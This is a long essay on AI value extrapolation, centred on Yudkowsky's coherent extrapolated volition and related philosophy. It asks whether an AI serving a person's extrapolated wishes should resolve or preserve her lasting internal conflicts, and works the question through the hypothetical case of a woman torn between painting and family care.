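# Should value extrapolation resolve or preserve a person's internal conflicts?

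## What value extrapolation is, and what counts as an internal conflict

Value extrapolation means working out what a person would want under better conditions, for instance if they knew more, had reflected longer and understood themselves better. Moral philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to explain how something can be bad for a person who wants it. AI researchers took it up in the early 2000s because people often ask for things in ignorance and regret them, so a very capable AI that carried out requests to the letter could do great harm. Proponents hope that an AI serving people's extrapolated wishes would do better.

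Value extrapolation is most promising for a person whose wishes agree once their mistakes are corrected. Many people are not like that. Someone may know the relevant facts, reason without error, and still want two incompatible lives. An AI that works for such a person needs a policy for handling the conflict. It could resolve the conflict, preserve it, give each side a share of influence, or leave the decision to the person. Choosing among these policies requires knowing what extrapolation involves and which conflicts remain after it.

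### Fred and the diamond

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A, but the person he asks knows that it is in B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of A his "decision" and the sense in which he still wants B his "volition".

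Yudkowsky describes in several ways what goes wrong if the helper just gives Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed. He will look back and wish he had chosen B, which would have satisfied him. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and wanted A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where it was, he would have asked for B. All these descriptions are true of Fred, which is a large part of why the example is persuasive. For a divided person, some can be true without the others. A woman who gives up one cherished pursuit for another may look back with regret whichever she chose, so predicted regret does not favour either. There may also be no missing fact, like the diamond's location, that anyone could tell her.

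Inferring what Fred would want from what we know about him takes a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". In the box example, the procedure only has to correct one false belief and work out Fred's choice again. The task is much harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. He would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. Yudkowsky expects that versions of Fred whose histories diverged by chance would probably write different AIs. He also points out that the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" guarantees nothing about a process, since someone could give that name to one that simulates replacing Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving leaves.

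Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference site about making AI systems pursue what people intend, divides the changes into three directions: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater "reflectivity", which covers self-knowledge and, to some degree, self-control. Its example of self-knowledge is a campaigner who believes he wants green shoes outlawed out of the goodness of his heart, but who would change his mind if he saw a printout of his emotions showing all his bitterness. The article acknowledges in passing that self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. A part here is a lasting cluster of desires and judgments that can oppose another cluster in the same person; the word does not imply a separate mind. For someone with an internal conflict, more self-control means more power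 for one part over another, and whoever designs the procedure has to specify which part gets that power.

### From Sidgwick to personal CEV

In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick began with people who want what they know is bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them, or revenge when reconciliation is in their true interest. They foresee the bad effects but do not feel them in advance, so the foresight does not change the desire. Sidgwick therefore considered defining a man's future good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. He called this a "hypothetical composition of impulsive forces", an image from mechanics, where a body acted on by several forces moves along their resultant. On this definition, the good of a person with conflicting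 desires is whatever results when all those desires, fully informed, act together.

Sidgwick thought this definition admissible but preferred one that gives the calm desire for one's good on the whole authority over conflicting desires. In an internal conflict, that desire may then overrule a stronger one, whereas composition counts every desire according to its strength.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), John Rawls adapted Sidgwick's formula to whole plans of life. Principles of rational choice first rule out the worse plans. Under these principles, one should take effective means to one's ends, prefer a plan that achieves everything another does and more, and prefer the better chance of success. The remaining plans form what Rawls calls a maximal class. By these principles, each is better than every plan outside the class, and none is better or worse than another within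 it. A person's good is then the plan from this class that he would choose with "deliberative rationality", meaning with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful consideration of the consequences.

Rawls saw that the principles may not narrow a person's choice to a single plan. Part of his solution is to assume in a footnote, for simplicity, that the person would choose exactly one. He also assumes the person has a coherent ordering, meaning that given any two plans, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them, and that these preferences are transitive (whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). This second assumption excludes anyone with an incomplete ranking, in which some option is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another.

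Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) changed the question put to the informed self, because a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. He does not want more information, for example, because he already has it all. Railton imagines that an actual person, A, becomes A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no errors in reasoning about means. A+ then reports what he would want himself to want if he were in A's actual position. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, but says this would make A's good "pluralistic" without making it problematic. This seems a fair reply about the nature of goodness, but it is less useful to an AI that must help with one life. A tie is also milder than a conflict, because a person who is indifferent between two sets of wants can toss a coin, but one who cares deeply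 about both loses something whichever is chosen.

Value extrapolation entered AI through Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI act on what extrapolated human wishes agree on. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommended Sidgwick-type theories to AI designers because human values are complex and hard to specify directly. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, pointed out that finding humanity's extrapolated wishes might require at least partly finding each individual's first. They call the individual version personal CEV. In their view, a philosophical definition of what is good for a person must give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case, whereas personal CEV only has to help an AI learn, with reasonable accuracy, what is good for someone. Personal CEV could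 therefore be usable even if it occasionally failed to give an answer, though how usable would depend on whether those failures affected trivial choices or major life decisions.

Muehlhauser and Williamson also distinguish between idealizing a person and extrapolating one. An idealized agent is a version of the person with stipulated characteristics, such as logical omniscience and infinite speed of thought. An extrapolated agent is what the person would be like after certain changes or experiences. It need not be ideal in any respect, but it must develop from the original person through a specified process. CEV uses extrapolation. The distinction matters a lot for a person with internal conflicts, because a theorist who idealizes can remove the conflict by stipulating that the person has consistent preferences, while one who extrapolates has to work through the process, at least in thought,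 to see whether the conflict remains.

Opinion is split on how much to expect from extrapolation. Like CEV, *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) aims at an idealized target rather than the preferences people reveal, but it objects that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem, and proposes instead a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a precursor but drops the assumption that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

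### Four kinds of conflict

Some conflicts rest on a mistaken belief. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country, wants his stomach to settle, and craves a tall glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he cannot tell that his craving works against his wish to recover. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of him, would want him to want clear fluids, even after allowing for how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Once Lonnie learns what milk would do, he no longer wants to act on the craving.

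Other conflicts concern means. A person wants one thing but hesitates between ways of getting it, or has settled on a poor way. Yudkowsky describes someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see and prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Such conflicts should be easy to resolve. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems shape human preferences, cites psychological research in which people often keep the same goal while changing the actions that serve it. But someone who has built rope contraptions for years may have come to love them for their own sake, in which case switching to the simpler method would deprive him of something he values.

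A disowned desire is a harder case. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, reasoning that a Fred with less hatred would reject the plan in horror. This exclusion depends on a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have or act on. It does not depend on information about Steve, since Fred could know everything about him and still hate him.

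That reasoning is easier to accept when the disowned desire is murderous than when a woman who was raised to be ashamed of her ambition sincerely wishes she didn't have it. The wish to be rid of a desire may need as much scrutiny as the desire itself. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and self-advocacy.

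Finally, a person can endorse two ends that interfere with each other. In Rawls's example, a traveller can visit Rome or Paris but not both. If Paris offers everything she wants from Rome and more, she should go to Paris. But often each city offers something the other lacks, and then this principle gives no answer. Neither wish rests on an error, neither is merely a means to the other, and she disowns neither. A choice of career can have the same structure with far more at stake.

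A conflict between parts of a person is stable if it remains after errors of fact and reasoning are corrected. Fred's hatred might be stable in this sense too, but Fred has taken a side against it, and an AI can at least follow him in that. When a person endorses both ends, the AI has no such guidance. It may take some work to establish that two endorsed ends are in stable conflict. A father who feels he must choose between his job and his children may simply be wrong about what the children need. Some apparent conflicts may also result from how the question is asked, since Kanwal and Tran report that people's stated preferences shift with whether an experimenter asks them to choose, rate or price the options.

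### What it means to resolve one

For an AI, resolving a person's internal conflict can mean modeling the person with one consistent ranking of outcomes. In a comment on the online version of Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, Yudkowsky wrote that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. He warned that extracting such a function from an accurate and therefore messy model of a human takes more than adding knowledge or running the model forward in time.

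"Resolve" can also mean only that the AI settles on a definite action, which may not require a ranking. Arbital's article describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function *u* fits these choices, because it would need *u*(onions) > *u*(pineapple) > *u*(mushrooms) > *u*(onions). An AI could still help sensibly. It could serve whatever the person picks when all three are on offer, serve the slice they would enjoy most, or let them choose and make sure the pizza is not poisonous. It could also work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. Circular preferences differ from a conflict between two ends the person endorses, but the example shows that an AI can find a definite way to help without a consistent ranking.

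The reverse also happens. Fred's helper knows that B ranks above A for Fred, but still has to decide what to do about it. Yudkowsky's list of options includes advising Fred, opening both boxes, handing him B, quietly moving the diamond into A, and letting him make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

The most intrusive way to resolve a conflict is to change the person so that she no longer has it. This can happen without anyone intending it. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems already help shape what people pay attention to and come to want. A system that kept encouraging one of a person's conflicting interests could weaken the other, even if its model of her didn't rank the two. She might never complain, but Sidgwick noticed that a lack of later regret proves little, because one of the worst effects of some conduct is that it changes what people desire, and a man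 may live "the life of a contented pig" until he dies.

These outcomes can occur separately. An AI could rank a woman's options and act on the ranking, yet leave her as torn as before. A parliament of selves, in which several extrapolated versions or parts of one person vote or bargain, can produce an action even if no member changes its view. CEV's rules for unsettled wishes mainly limit what the AI may do. An AI's need for a consistent ranking is therefore not, on its own, a reason to end the person's conflict.

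### Ines

Ines is a hypothetical person invented for this report. She wants to paint seriously and to care for her family, and she endorses both aims. Four lives are open to her. In Studio, she paints full time and other people do most of the caring. In Home, she cares for her family and hardly paints. In Halves, she divides her week between the two. Drift is her current life, in which she gets around to a little of each. The scores, out of 10, show how well each life serves the part of her that wants to paint and the part that wants to care for her family, after she has corrected her errors of fact and reasoning.

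| Life | Painting part | Family part |
|---|---|---|
| Studio | 10 | 1 |
| Home | 1 | 10 |
| Halves | 6 | 6 |
| Drift (her present life) | 3 | 3 |

Within a column, a higher number means that the life serves that part of her better, and the size of the gaps matters as well as the order. The table gives no way to convert numbers in one column into numbers in another, so the 10 for painting in Studio and the 10 for family in Home may stand for quite different amounts. Muehlhauser and Williamson raise the same difficulty about one person at different times. Even with a number for every preference, it is unclear how to compare the numbers she assigns at one time with those she assigns at another.

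## What coherent extrapolated volition does with a conflict that persists

In the best-known sentence on CEV, Yudkowsky has the AI serve our wishes "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges, where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". Ines's wishes to paint and to care for her family still interfere with each other after her mistakes have been corrected. A natural objection is that CEV keeps whatever converges and discards the rest, so Ines would lose one of her aims or perhaps both.

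The charge conflates declining to act on a wish with removing it from the AI's model of the person. Ines still has her wish if the AI declines to act on it, but an AI that removes the wish from its model of her and then acts on what remains has taken a side in her conflict. Yudkowsky mostly asks the AI to decline to act. He asks it to remove a desire when the person disowns it, and a later version of the proposal also removes some desires that the person would rather keep.

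### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes an extrapolated volition with three quantities, which he warns are ad hoc and will probably give way to something more elegant.

Spread is unpredictability in what the person would want. If the best possible estimate is a 30% chance that the person will want a banana tomorrow, that uncertainty counts as spread whether it comes from quantum randomness, from facts that are fixed but unknown, or from a calculation too large to carry out.

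Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly that you wanted one if you didn't. Fred can also be muddled about the diamond. He might refuse even to consider that it is in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be bewildered to find box A empty.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Her actual decision is at distance zero. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained the volition. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance, she would not understand it at all as she is now.

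Ines's table of scores doesn't show which of these fits her. Her case is spread if some ways of extrapolating her end with a contented painter and others with a contented carer. It is muddle, like that of the person with the banana, if she would want to swap into Home whenever she had Studio, and into Studio whenever she had Home. But she might instead stand by whichever life she had and still mourn the other. That attitude doesn't contradict itself, yet Yudkowsky's gloss on muddle includes cases of "damned if you do and damned if you don't", which seems to cover her anyway. If so, muddle includes both a person who cannot hold a preference for a day and a person who loves two things, and a scheme that marks down muddle will mark down both.

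Distance helps Ines more, because Yudkowsky's scheme gives a volition less force the further it is from the person as she is now. The finding that she is torn is very close, since she would agree with it at once. Perhaps after another fifty years of reflection she would be glad to have given up painting, and someone could then claim that her conflict had a solution all along, but that solution would carry less force because it is far from who she is now.

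### What the rules tell the AI to do

In the 2004 essay, muddle is a property of one person, while coherence holds between people. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated individual volitions that are unmuddled and unspread on the point in question, with no strong disagreement against them. It falls as more people disagree and rises as more agree, with people adding more to it when their emotions are stronger or their philosophy is more settled. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suggests that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

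CEV therefore gives a person less influence over a question when she has an inner conflict about it. This applies whichever side she takes, because muddle weakens opposition as well as support. For example, if CEV were used to decide on a general rule that favoured family care over creative work, a man who has never cared about anything except his family would count in full. Ines, if her conflict registered as muddle, would count for little on either side, although she may understand better than he does what people would lose under the rule. Reducing her influence has some justification, since someone who would complain either way gives an AI poor guidance. But it shifts influence towards single-minded people, and being single-minded is weak evidence of having reflected well.

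Other rules in CEV work in her favour. When humankind's course is unpredictable, CEV should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, and the narrower the future the AI would steer towards, the more agreement it needs. Spread, muddle and distance weaken a "yes" faster than a "no".

Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, a prediction that Ines will probably end up devoted to painting would be a weak reason to move her into Studio, but a better reason to warn her before she burns her canvases.

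If spread and muddle together grow too large, the young AI leaves the problem pending rather than guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. Asked how CEV forces individual volitions to cohere, Yudkowsky replies that it "doesn't force anything". There may be nothing that humanity wants in the relevant sense, and if so, the procedure should report that.

All of this concerns humanity as a whole, so it has to be adapted to apply to one woman. Yudkowsky did some of this himself, in a remark reproduced on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about CEV. He explains that he never meant the word "coherent" to guarantee that an extrapolated volition would be coherent. An AI that its builders run on "an extrapolated human" should act only on the coherent parts. Where there are several attractors, meaning stable states in which reflection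 might settle, it should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". A satisficing avenue is one that is good enough, though not necessarily the best. On this account, an AI serving Ines alone would keep both of her lives available.

A 2026 exchange on LessWrong supports a similar reading with a different argument. One post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, argues that the outcome for a person can depend on whether he gains knowledge before or after he gains the power to modify himself. If Hitler first learned economics and sociology, for example, he might discover that he had blamed the Jews for things that had quite different causes. But he might make his hatred permanent if he gained control over his own mind before learning this.

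A commenter objected that the 2004 definitions already cover this. In the commenter's view, sensitivity to the order of steps counts as "spread" within one person, and CEV should look for what all of that person's possible extrapolations have in common. The same commenter admitted that the essay doesn't specify how to weigh extrapolations that disagree. This gap could matter a good deal for Ines. If she settles on Studio in 999 extrapolations out of 1,000, it isn't clear whether the AI must make an effort to keep Home open for the remaining one.

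CEV as Yudkowsky designed it would also rarely have reason to plan her life. He imagined it choosing a set of background rules small enough for people to learn in a reasonable time, and leaving the details of individual lives alone. He expected the result to be good enough for the population, but warned that it might not match any individual's best decision.

The objection that extrapolation erases conflict is stronger against personal CEV, which takes only one person's wishes as input. The coherence rules can't be applied there until someone decides to treat her parts, or her possible futures, as if they were people. Yudkowsky refused to start from separate individual volitions partly because the programmers would then have to define permanently what counts as an individual and how individuals interact. A designer who applied his rules within Ines would likewise have to define what counts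 as a part.

### Fred's hatred of Steve

Two clauses of the formula do remove parts of a person. The first has CEV extrapolate what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were", and the second requires the whole to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Yudkowsky justifies the first clause on the grounds that every human being is inconsistent under reflection and has parts they would change given the choice.

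Fred's hatred of Steve is again the worked example. In the simpler version, Fred consciously holds that murder is wrong but has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve. Yudkowsky denies that carrying out the murder would help Fred. In the fuller version, already described, Fred has decided on the murder and rationalizes it. He also hopes to hate nobody, which he pictures as becoming a "celestial being of pure energy". That picture is a myth from his home islands, so the AI checks whether the hope would survive his learning this. It would, and it would deepen over the years. Finally, the AI consults the version of Fred with less hatred, who is horrified at the plan.

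The check on the myth is the best step in this procedure, because it holds Fred's better side to the same standard of fact as his hatred. The last step is weaker. The AI turns down Fred's hatred and consults the calmer man who results, but it doesn't also turn down his conscience and consult the more ruthless man, who would presumably think the scruples silly. The calmer Fred's horror is no reason to prefer him, since each man would approve of himself. A better reason is that Fred, as he is now, already wants to become the calmer man and would go on wanting it. Yudkowsky classes the result as a medium-distance volition, so Fred would need a good deal of persuading. He suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, we would treat Fred's predictable regret over Steve as a short-distance matter, like his regret over the diamond.

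The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" applies earlier. The procedure asks which of his desires Fred wants his volition to include before it asks what sort of AI that volition wants. A desire can therefore be dropped before it influences the second answer. A woman whose upbringing made her ashamed of her ambition might exclude it if the procedure asked her as she is, but keep it if the procedure asked after she understood where the shame came from. Yudkowsky leaves room for asking at that later point. To find out what someone means by "wiser", he suggests asking which definition she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then asking the resulting self again, and keeping track of the growing distance. He does not say how many rounds a disowned desire should get before the procedure drops it.

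Under both clauses, the person determines the direction of the extrapolation. Yudkowsky considers having the programmers extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred, but prefers not to. The view that compassion is better is itself a human judgment, and he wants the extrapolation to take it from people rather than from programmers. As a result, someone with no wish to be kinder keeps his cruelty. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* likewise argues that people who do not care about others will see no reason to start caring.

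We can only guess how often hatred would survive reflection. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), LessWrong author habryka guesses that the vast majority of people, including those we call bad, would on reflection want a world full of flourishing beings. habryka also suggests that much of what looks like evil in a ruler is what it takes to stay in power, and would lose its point once he was secure. One commenter doubted this, arguing that plenty of people enjoy dominating others for its own sake and that a zealot's wish for sinners to burn might outlive his belief in God. Another replied that cruelty could be a normal part of human nature and people could still reliably discard it on reflection. Nobody in the exchange had data on this kind of reflection, and habryka describes the post as quickly written.

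The post does offer an alternative to Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred. It allows that a ruler's hatred might last through reflection, but argues that it would probably stay small beside everything else he wanted. He might torment a few thousand enemies and let the rest of the universe prosper. No part of him would have been removed. Steve, though, would be much better off if the AI left out Fred's hatred. Any objection to removing parts of people has to account for cases where the part is a wish for someone's death.

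Arbital's later account of CEV goes further than the 2004 essay and considers the possibility that most of humanity, even after extrapolation, would be "selfish bastards" who would happily own artificial people as slaves. It suggests that the AI first extrapolate everyone, and that the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors then accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any decision process that, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. Arbital's summary refers to "weighted portions" of decision processes, which suggests that the AI could exclude part of a person and keep the rest.

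Under this fallback, Fred could lose his hatred even if he were proud of it. Arbital defends the exclusion as poetic justice, because a part that would unilaterally override others cannot fairly object when others do the same to it. This answers the part's objection, but less clearly that of a person who has other wishes and wanted this one counted among them. The charge of erasure is correct here, but only for parts that would endanger other people, and neither of Ines's aims would.

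### What Yudkowsky took back

Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused two purposes. He had described CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", a set of arrangements people might enjoy living under. He had also described it as an initial dynamic, the first procedure an AI runs, meant only to find out what procedure people would want in its place. The final text still contains the confusion, along with a correction.

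The correction applies to the rules on coherence and influence. They now belong to the Nice Place to Live, and Yudkowsky would allow them into the initial dynamic only if they didn't make that dynamic too hard to change. He worried that if the starting procedure required compromise about everything, people would also have to compromise over whether to keep requiring it, and might never get rid of it. So perhaps a sufficiently strong win should be enough to rewrite the procedure outright.

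This could help or hurt people with lasting conflicts, because neither the discount on muddled wishes nor the rule that a "yes" needs more agreement than a "no" is a fixed part of the design any longer. A large and single-minded majority might write a successor that makes less room for ambivalence. Two other parts of the document still offer such people some protection. The definition of CEV calls for keeping options open where extrapolations diverge, and in his answers to questions, Yudkowsky treats forcing a confident answer as a serious error.

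One of those answers could reward removing a conflict. Yudkowsky would accept a search over a few plausible definitions of what humanity "wants", judged only by whether they give a coherent output. The AI extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree. If they don't, it tries one other order of evaluation, and gives up if that fails too. As safeguards, the search must be small, accept a good-enough result, and include no procedure that forces coherence where none exists, and a "Last Judge" checks that the answer makes sense.

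Suppose a designer used this search for Ines alone. One order of reflection leaves her torn. In the other, she practises contentment with her present duties before she thinks about art, and ends up wanting only Home. The search would select the second order only because it ended the conflict. Although neither order forced her wishes together, the AI would then proceed as if she had never wanted to paint. A Last Judge might not notice, because a woman who wants to look after her family makes sense. The search may be reasonable for a whole population, where a few definitions of "want" might all fail for technical reasons, but in personal CEV it would favour people without conflicts.

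### Pizza, and then Ines

According to Arbital, the AI should ignore the places where wishes fail to cohere. If they fail to cohere everywhere, the designers have probably picked a silly way to construe volition and should think again. For example, people coherently want not to be killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but they disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the deaths and leave the toppings alone.

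Ignoring a disagreement over toppings is harmless because people can go on choosing their own, but ignoring Ines's conflict leaves her in Drift, the life she has when nobody does anything. An AI following Yudkowsky's instruction to hold avenues open would have to do more than ignore the conflict, because children grow up and a painter who stops for ten years may not get her skill back. It might have to work quite hard to keep both Studio and Home available to her.

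Arbital's example of circular preferences among pizza toppings is closer to her situation because it concerns one person. Experimenters in behavioural economics can produce such circles by arranging three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. One of the four ways to help described earlier is to work out what the person would ask for once they understood the circle. Arbital adds that if the answer varies wildly depending on how the circle is explained, the helper should go back to one of the other three.

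The helper could also be unhelpful in four ways. It could refuse to deal with anyone whose preferences fit no utility function, or just emit error noises. It could serve its own favourite, green peppers, which the person likes less than any topping in the circle. Or it could serve pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best. As the pepperoni case shows, the helper may use enjoyment to choose among the toppings someone accepts, but not to overrule that person's principles.

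Some of the ways to help would not work for Ines. She has no circle to learn about, so explaining one to her would change nothing. Letting her pick from all four lives at once would produce an answer, but it might only reflect whichever part of her was strongest that day. Measuring her enjoyment would supply the common scale that her table lacks, but it might well mislead. If she enjoys painting and sees caring for her family as partly a duty, the measure would favour Studio for the same reason that it would favour pepperoni for the vegetarian.

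The remaining way to help is to leave the choice with her and only warn her against bad options. Of the six possible pairs of lives in her table, both parts' scores agree on only one. Halves beats Drift by 6 to 3 for painting and 6 to 3 for family. An AI that acted only on what coheres within her could therefore warn her against staying in Drift while Halves is available. It could not tell her to take Halves, because the painting scores favour Studio over it and the family scores favour Home. The AI could advise against one life but could not recommend any, which is roughly what we would expect from the 2004 rules.

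Since Halves is the only move from Drift that improves both scores, a hastily designed AI might take the parts' agreement as an instruction, move her there, and treat the conflict as settled. Both parts would gain, but she would lose the chance to decide that one of them deserved most of her life. The rule about open options is meant to prevent that loss.

The outcome would be different if Ines disowned one of her aims. Suppose she longed to paint but sincerely wished she didn't, and still wished this after learning everything relevant about herself. CEV's clauses would then exclude the longing from her volition, much as they exclude Fred's hatred from his, even though her longing threatens nobody. An AI that followed these clauses would be right to exclude it only if her wish to be rid of the longing deserved more authority than the longing itself.

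## The case for resolving the conflict

An AI that followed Yudkowsky's rules would warn Ines against Drift, keep her other possible lives open, and leave her as torn as before. Several philosophers and AI researchers would want it to do more. Some think a person who had reflected properly would no longer be divided. Others think that people suffer from being torn and want to be less divided, or that an AI needs a single ranking of Ines's options before it can act sensibly for her.

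### Conflicts that rest on mistakes

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind at the right moments, and the desires that survive count as rational. Brandt described several ways a desire can go wrong. It may depend on a false belief. The person may have absorbed it from the people around him without learning whether its object suits him. He may have generalized from one untypical experience, or early deprivation may have left him wanting something far more than he will enjoy having it.

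Ines's conflict could rest on mistakes like these. Perhaps she thinks her family needs her at home every evening because of one bad winter when they did. Perhaps she wants to paint full time because a parent praised nothing else she did. If dwelling on the facts weakened one of these desires, it would ease her conflict without anyone having to choose between them. But Brandt's procedure tests each desire separately against the facts that bear on it, so both of hers may pass and still conflict.

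Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) sets a more demanding standard for reflection. For Smith, what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, that is, if she had no false beliefs, had all the relevant true ones, and deliberated correctly. Correct deliberation includes looking for a set of desires that is "systematically justifiable". To find one, she asks whether her desires would make more sense together if she added a more general desire that explained and supported them. If the enlarged set is more coherent and unified, it is rationally preferable, and she has a reason to acquire the general desire and perhaps to lose particular desires that don't fit with it.

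Smith's view changes which conflicts count as stable. If disunity among desires is itself a defect of reasoning, Ines still has reasoning to do, so it is too early to call her conflict stable.

The best reply is that a set of desires can become more unified without becoming any easier to act on. Suppose Ines comes to see painting and caring for her family as two ways of paying close attention to something outside herself. This general desire explains why she values both and makes each easier to defend, but she still can't do both on the same Tuesday evening. She could end the conflict by dropping one aim, but a set of desires built around painting and a set built around her family might be equally unified, so seeking unity would not help her choose. Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, which would mean there is one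 right answer for someone in Ines's exact position. But that is a prediction about how ideal reflection would end, and a designer can't rely on it.

The argument from error does establish that an AI should look hard for mistakes before deciding what to do with the conflicts that remain. An AI that treated every apparent conflict as deep would do nothing for the father who is simply wrong about what his children need.

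### The wish to be whole

Harry Frankfurt, who made second-order desires central to the philosophy of action, described an unwilling addict who wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. The addict has taken a side against his craving, so giving in to it is a defeat for him. Frankfurt later emphasized that a person can be divided in her second-order desires too, and may not know which desire she wants to act on. He called the absence of this division "wholeheartedness". A wholehearted person may still feel a desire she rejects, but she isn't divided about rejecting it.

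*On How Practical Identities Form a Successful Guide for Practical Deliberation* (van Gils, 2019), a philosophy dissertation about deciding what to do when one's commitments conflict, describes Frankfurt as a defender of the "Unification Ideal". Frankfurt held that the things a person cares about, together with their order of importance to him, effectively answer the question of how he should live. On this view, Ines has half an answer, because she knows what she cares about but has no order of importance for those things.

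Christine Korsgaard, another defender of the ideal, starts from practical identities, her term for descriptions under which people value themselves and find their actions worth doing, such as being a parent or a painter. Everyone has several, and Korsgaard thinks we have to unite them into a coherent whole. She also thinks agency itself requires unity. For an action to be Ines's, it has to come from Ines as a whole, not merely from some force at work in her. If her painting part and her family part took turns controlling her body, it would be hard to say she was choosing anything. Van Gils reconstructs a related worry, that someone who pursues a project while also undermining it does not look committed to it.

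If Ines shares this ideal, an AI that resolved her conflict would be doing what she wants. CEV already accounts for such wishes, and hers could count in the same way as Fred's hope to hate nobody.

But Ines's wish to be whole, unlike Fred's hope, doesn't specify which desire should go. Van Gils gives the example of Juliet, who can unify herself by putting either Romeo or the Capulets first. Either ordering satisfies the ideal, so she needs some other principle to choose between them. An AI that acted on Ines's wish would need one too. Without it, the AI might strengthen whichever side was easier to strengthen, and she would end up wholehearted about a life it had picked for convenience.

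Frankfurt and Korsgaard are also less demanding than they first appear. Frankfurt advises someone who can't overcome an inner division to "be sure to hang on to your sense of humor". Korsgaard tells us to harmonize our identities when we can. Neither remark supports changing a person so that she can no longer feel the conflict. David Velleman has also argued against Frankfurt that wholeheartedness may not be healthy to want.

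*Is Practical Deliberation Bound by a Coherency Requirement?* (2022) offers a more direct challenge. It opens with someone who cares fundamentally about both career and family, and rejects three reasons for thinking that she must make her motives coherent: she can do only one action at a time, her motives themselves come with some pressure towards coherence, and conflicting motives give her an incoherent basis for decisions. It concludes that she can express herself autonomously, as the conflicted person she is, by acting on both motives over several actions.

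This seems right about most of Ines's week. She can paint on Monday and be at home on Tuesday, and fully endorse what she is doing each day. Van Gils proposes that a person in her position should explore whether she sees the division as part of who she is, and then which ways of living it out she is comfortable with. The reply is weaker for choices a person can make only once, such as whether Juliet marries Romeo, or whether Ines accepts a two-year residency abroad while her children are small.

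### What being torn costs

Less internal conflict might make a person better off even if she has no wish to resolve it. In *Conflict among personal strivings*, Emmons and King (1988) asked 88 undergraduates in two studies to list 15 personal strivings, meaning things they typically tried to do in everyday life. The students rated how much the strivings conflicted and how ambivalent they felt about each. They also recorded their moods and physical symptoms, in diaries and when prompted during the day.

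Students who reported more conflict and ambivalence also had more negative emotion, depression, neuroticism and psychosomatic complaints. Those with more conflict had more illnesses and more visits to the health center over the past year. Ratings of conflict and ambivalence were stable when measured again a year later, and they predicted psychosomatic complaints over time. In a third study, which sampled students' thoughts and activities at random over three weeks, students were less likely to act on conflicting strivings but spent more time thinking about them. This sounds a lot like Drift, in which Ines does a little of everything and presumably spends time thinking about what she isn't doing.

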